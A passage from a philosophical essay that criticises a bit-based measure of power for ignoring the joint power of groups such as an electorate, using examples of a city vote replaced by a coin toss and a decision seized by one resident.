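If the missing power belongs to groups, a modeller can score groups directly. The population's power would then depend on how well groups can attain shared goals, the alternative that Heitzig and Potham mention in passing. When the coin replaces the vote, the sum over the three goals for the electorate, scored as one group, falls from 3 to 1.5, so its power falls from about 1.585 bits to 0.585. The loss is exactly one bit in both the town and the city.

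Individualists can accept this without attributing power to a structure, because the electorate consists of people and the voting rule only enables them to decide together. But the proposal requires giving up (P0), because we cannot work out what a coalition can do from its members' separate scores. In the city, for example, 1,000 voters who vote as a bloc while everyone else votes at random decide the result about 68 per cent of the time. Adding their individual chances of being decisive would give 80 per cent. Abizadeh and Vetta likewise see no reason to expect a bloc's power to equal the sum of its members' powers, though they think a bloc should have at least as much power as its most powerful member.

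A harder problem is choosing which coalitions to score. Five people can form 31 groups, counting each person alone as a group, and the number of possible groups in the city has more than 300,000 digits. Including them all would also attribute power to every crowd that might form, which theorists of domination try to avoid.

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) say that a set of people has a collective ability to frustrate someone's choice only if its members would in fact coordinate to do so if each cared enough. In their model, two people can stop a third from doing something only if both make a sacrifice. There are two stable patterns of behaviour. In one, both contribute whenever the result is worth the sacrifice to each of them, so together they have the ability to stop the third person. In the other, each expects the other to stay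 out, so neither contributes however much they care, and they lack that ability.

The electorate plausibly passes this test if people turn out. Residents who all care about the school need only vote for it, and the count combines their votes without any further agreement, but some may stay at home because one vote rarely matters. Buyers in a competitive market usually fail the test, even if they could change the price by acting together. The groups themselves hold joint power, though the voting rule and people's expectations of one another help determine which groups have it.

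Chin and colleagues also accept that groups can have control, and they say that a claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. The electorate can therefore lose control of what the city builds while each resident keeps control over where to live and work.

### Does only individual power matter?

Axiom (P0) may be a moral claim rather than a description of what groups can do. Heitzig and Potham say that the idea of minimal individual rights can motivate the strong aversion to inequality in their axioms. With ξ = 1, for instance, no gain to a person who has one bit of power can offset taking another person's last bit. Someone with this concern for individuals might want to keep powerful groups out of the total, because a majority's control over a minority could otherwise offset the minority's loss.

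This is a serious reason for (P0), but normative individualism does not require the axiom. Losing joint control can be bad *for individuals*, and how bad depends on what they want. If residents' wishes were independent coin flips, the city's vote would satisfy only about 400 more people on average than a coin toss, so very little would be lost. Suppose instead that 600,000 residents want the school. The vote satisfies all of them, while a coin toss satisfies about 500,000 people on average. A normative individualist has good reason to care about the difference of 100,000. Heitzig and Potham's measure cannot show this loss because they designed it not to depend on people's actual goals.

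Following the axiom can also lead to bad exchanges. Suppose the council abolishes the city's vote but gives every resident a 3 per cent chance of winning a bicycle previously out of reach. If owning a bicycle is among the residents' possible goals, this adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to each resident's sum, while replacing the vote with the coin toss subtracts only 0.0008. Each resident's power and the population's power therefore rise slightly, although the electorate no longer decides anything. A fuller model might count other harms, such as officials neglecting the roads because they no longer face voters, but it would still give almost no weight to the loss of joint control itself.

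### A missing holder of power

Agentless disempowerment raises a different problem. When the woman lost six of her eight livelihoods, her score reflected the loss but not its source. In the city, the source may be obvious, but the measure leaves out the electorate, which may hold power jointly.

The same gap appears when someone *does* take the power. If one resident seizes the decision and builds whichever project he prefers, his power rises to about 1.585 bits. The measure scores everyone else by averaging over his possible goals, so they have an even chance of either project and 0.585 bits each, as with the coin toss. Although one man has taken a decision that belonged to a million people, population power again falls by less than 0.001 bits.
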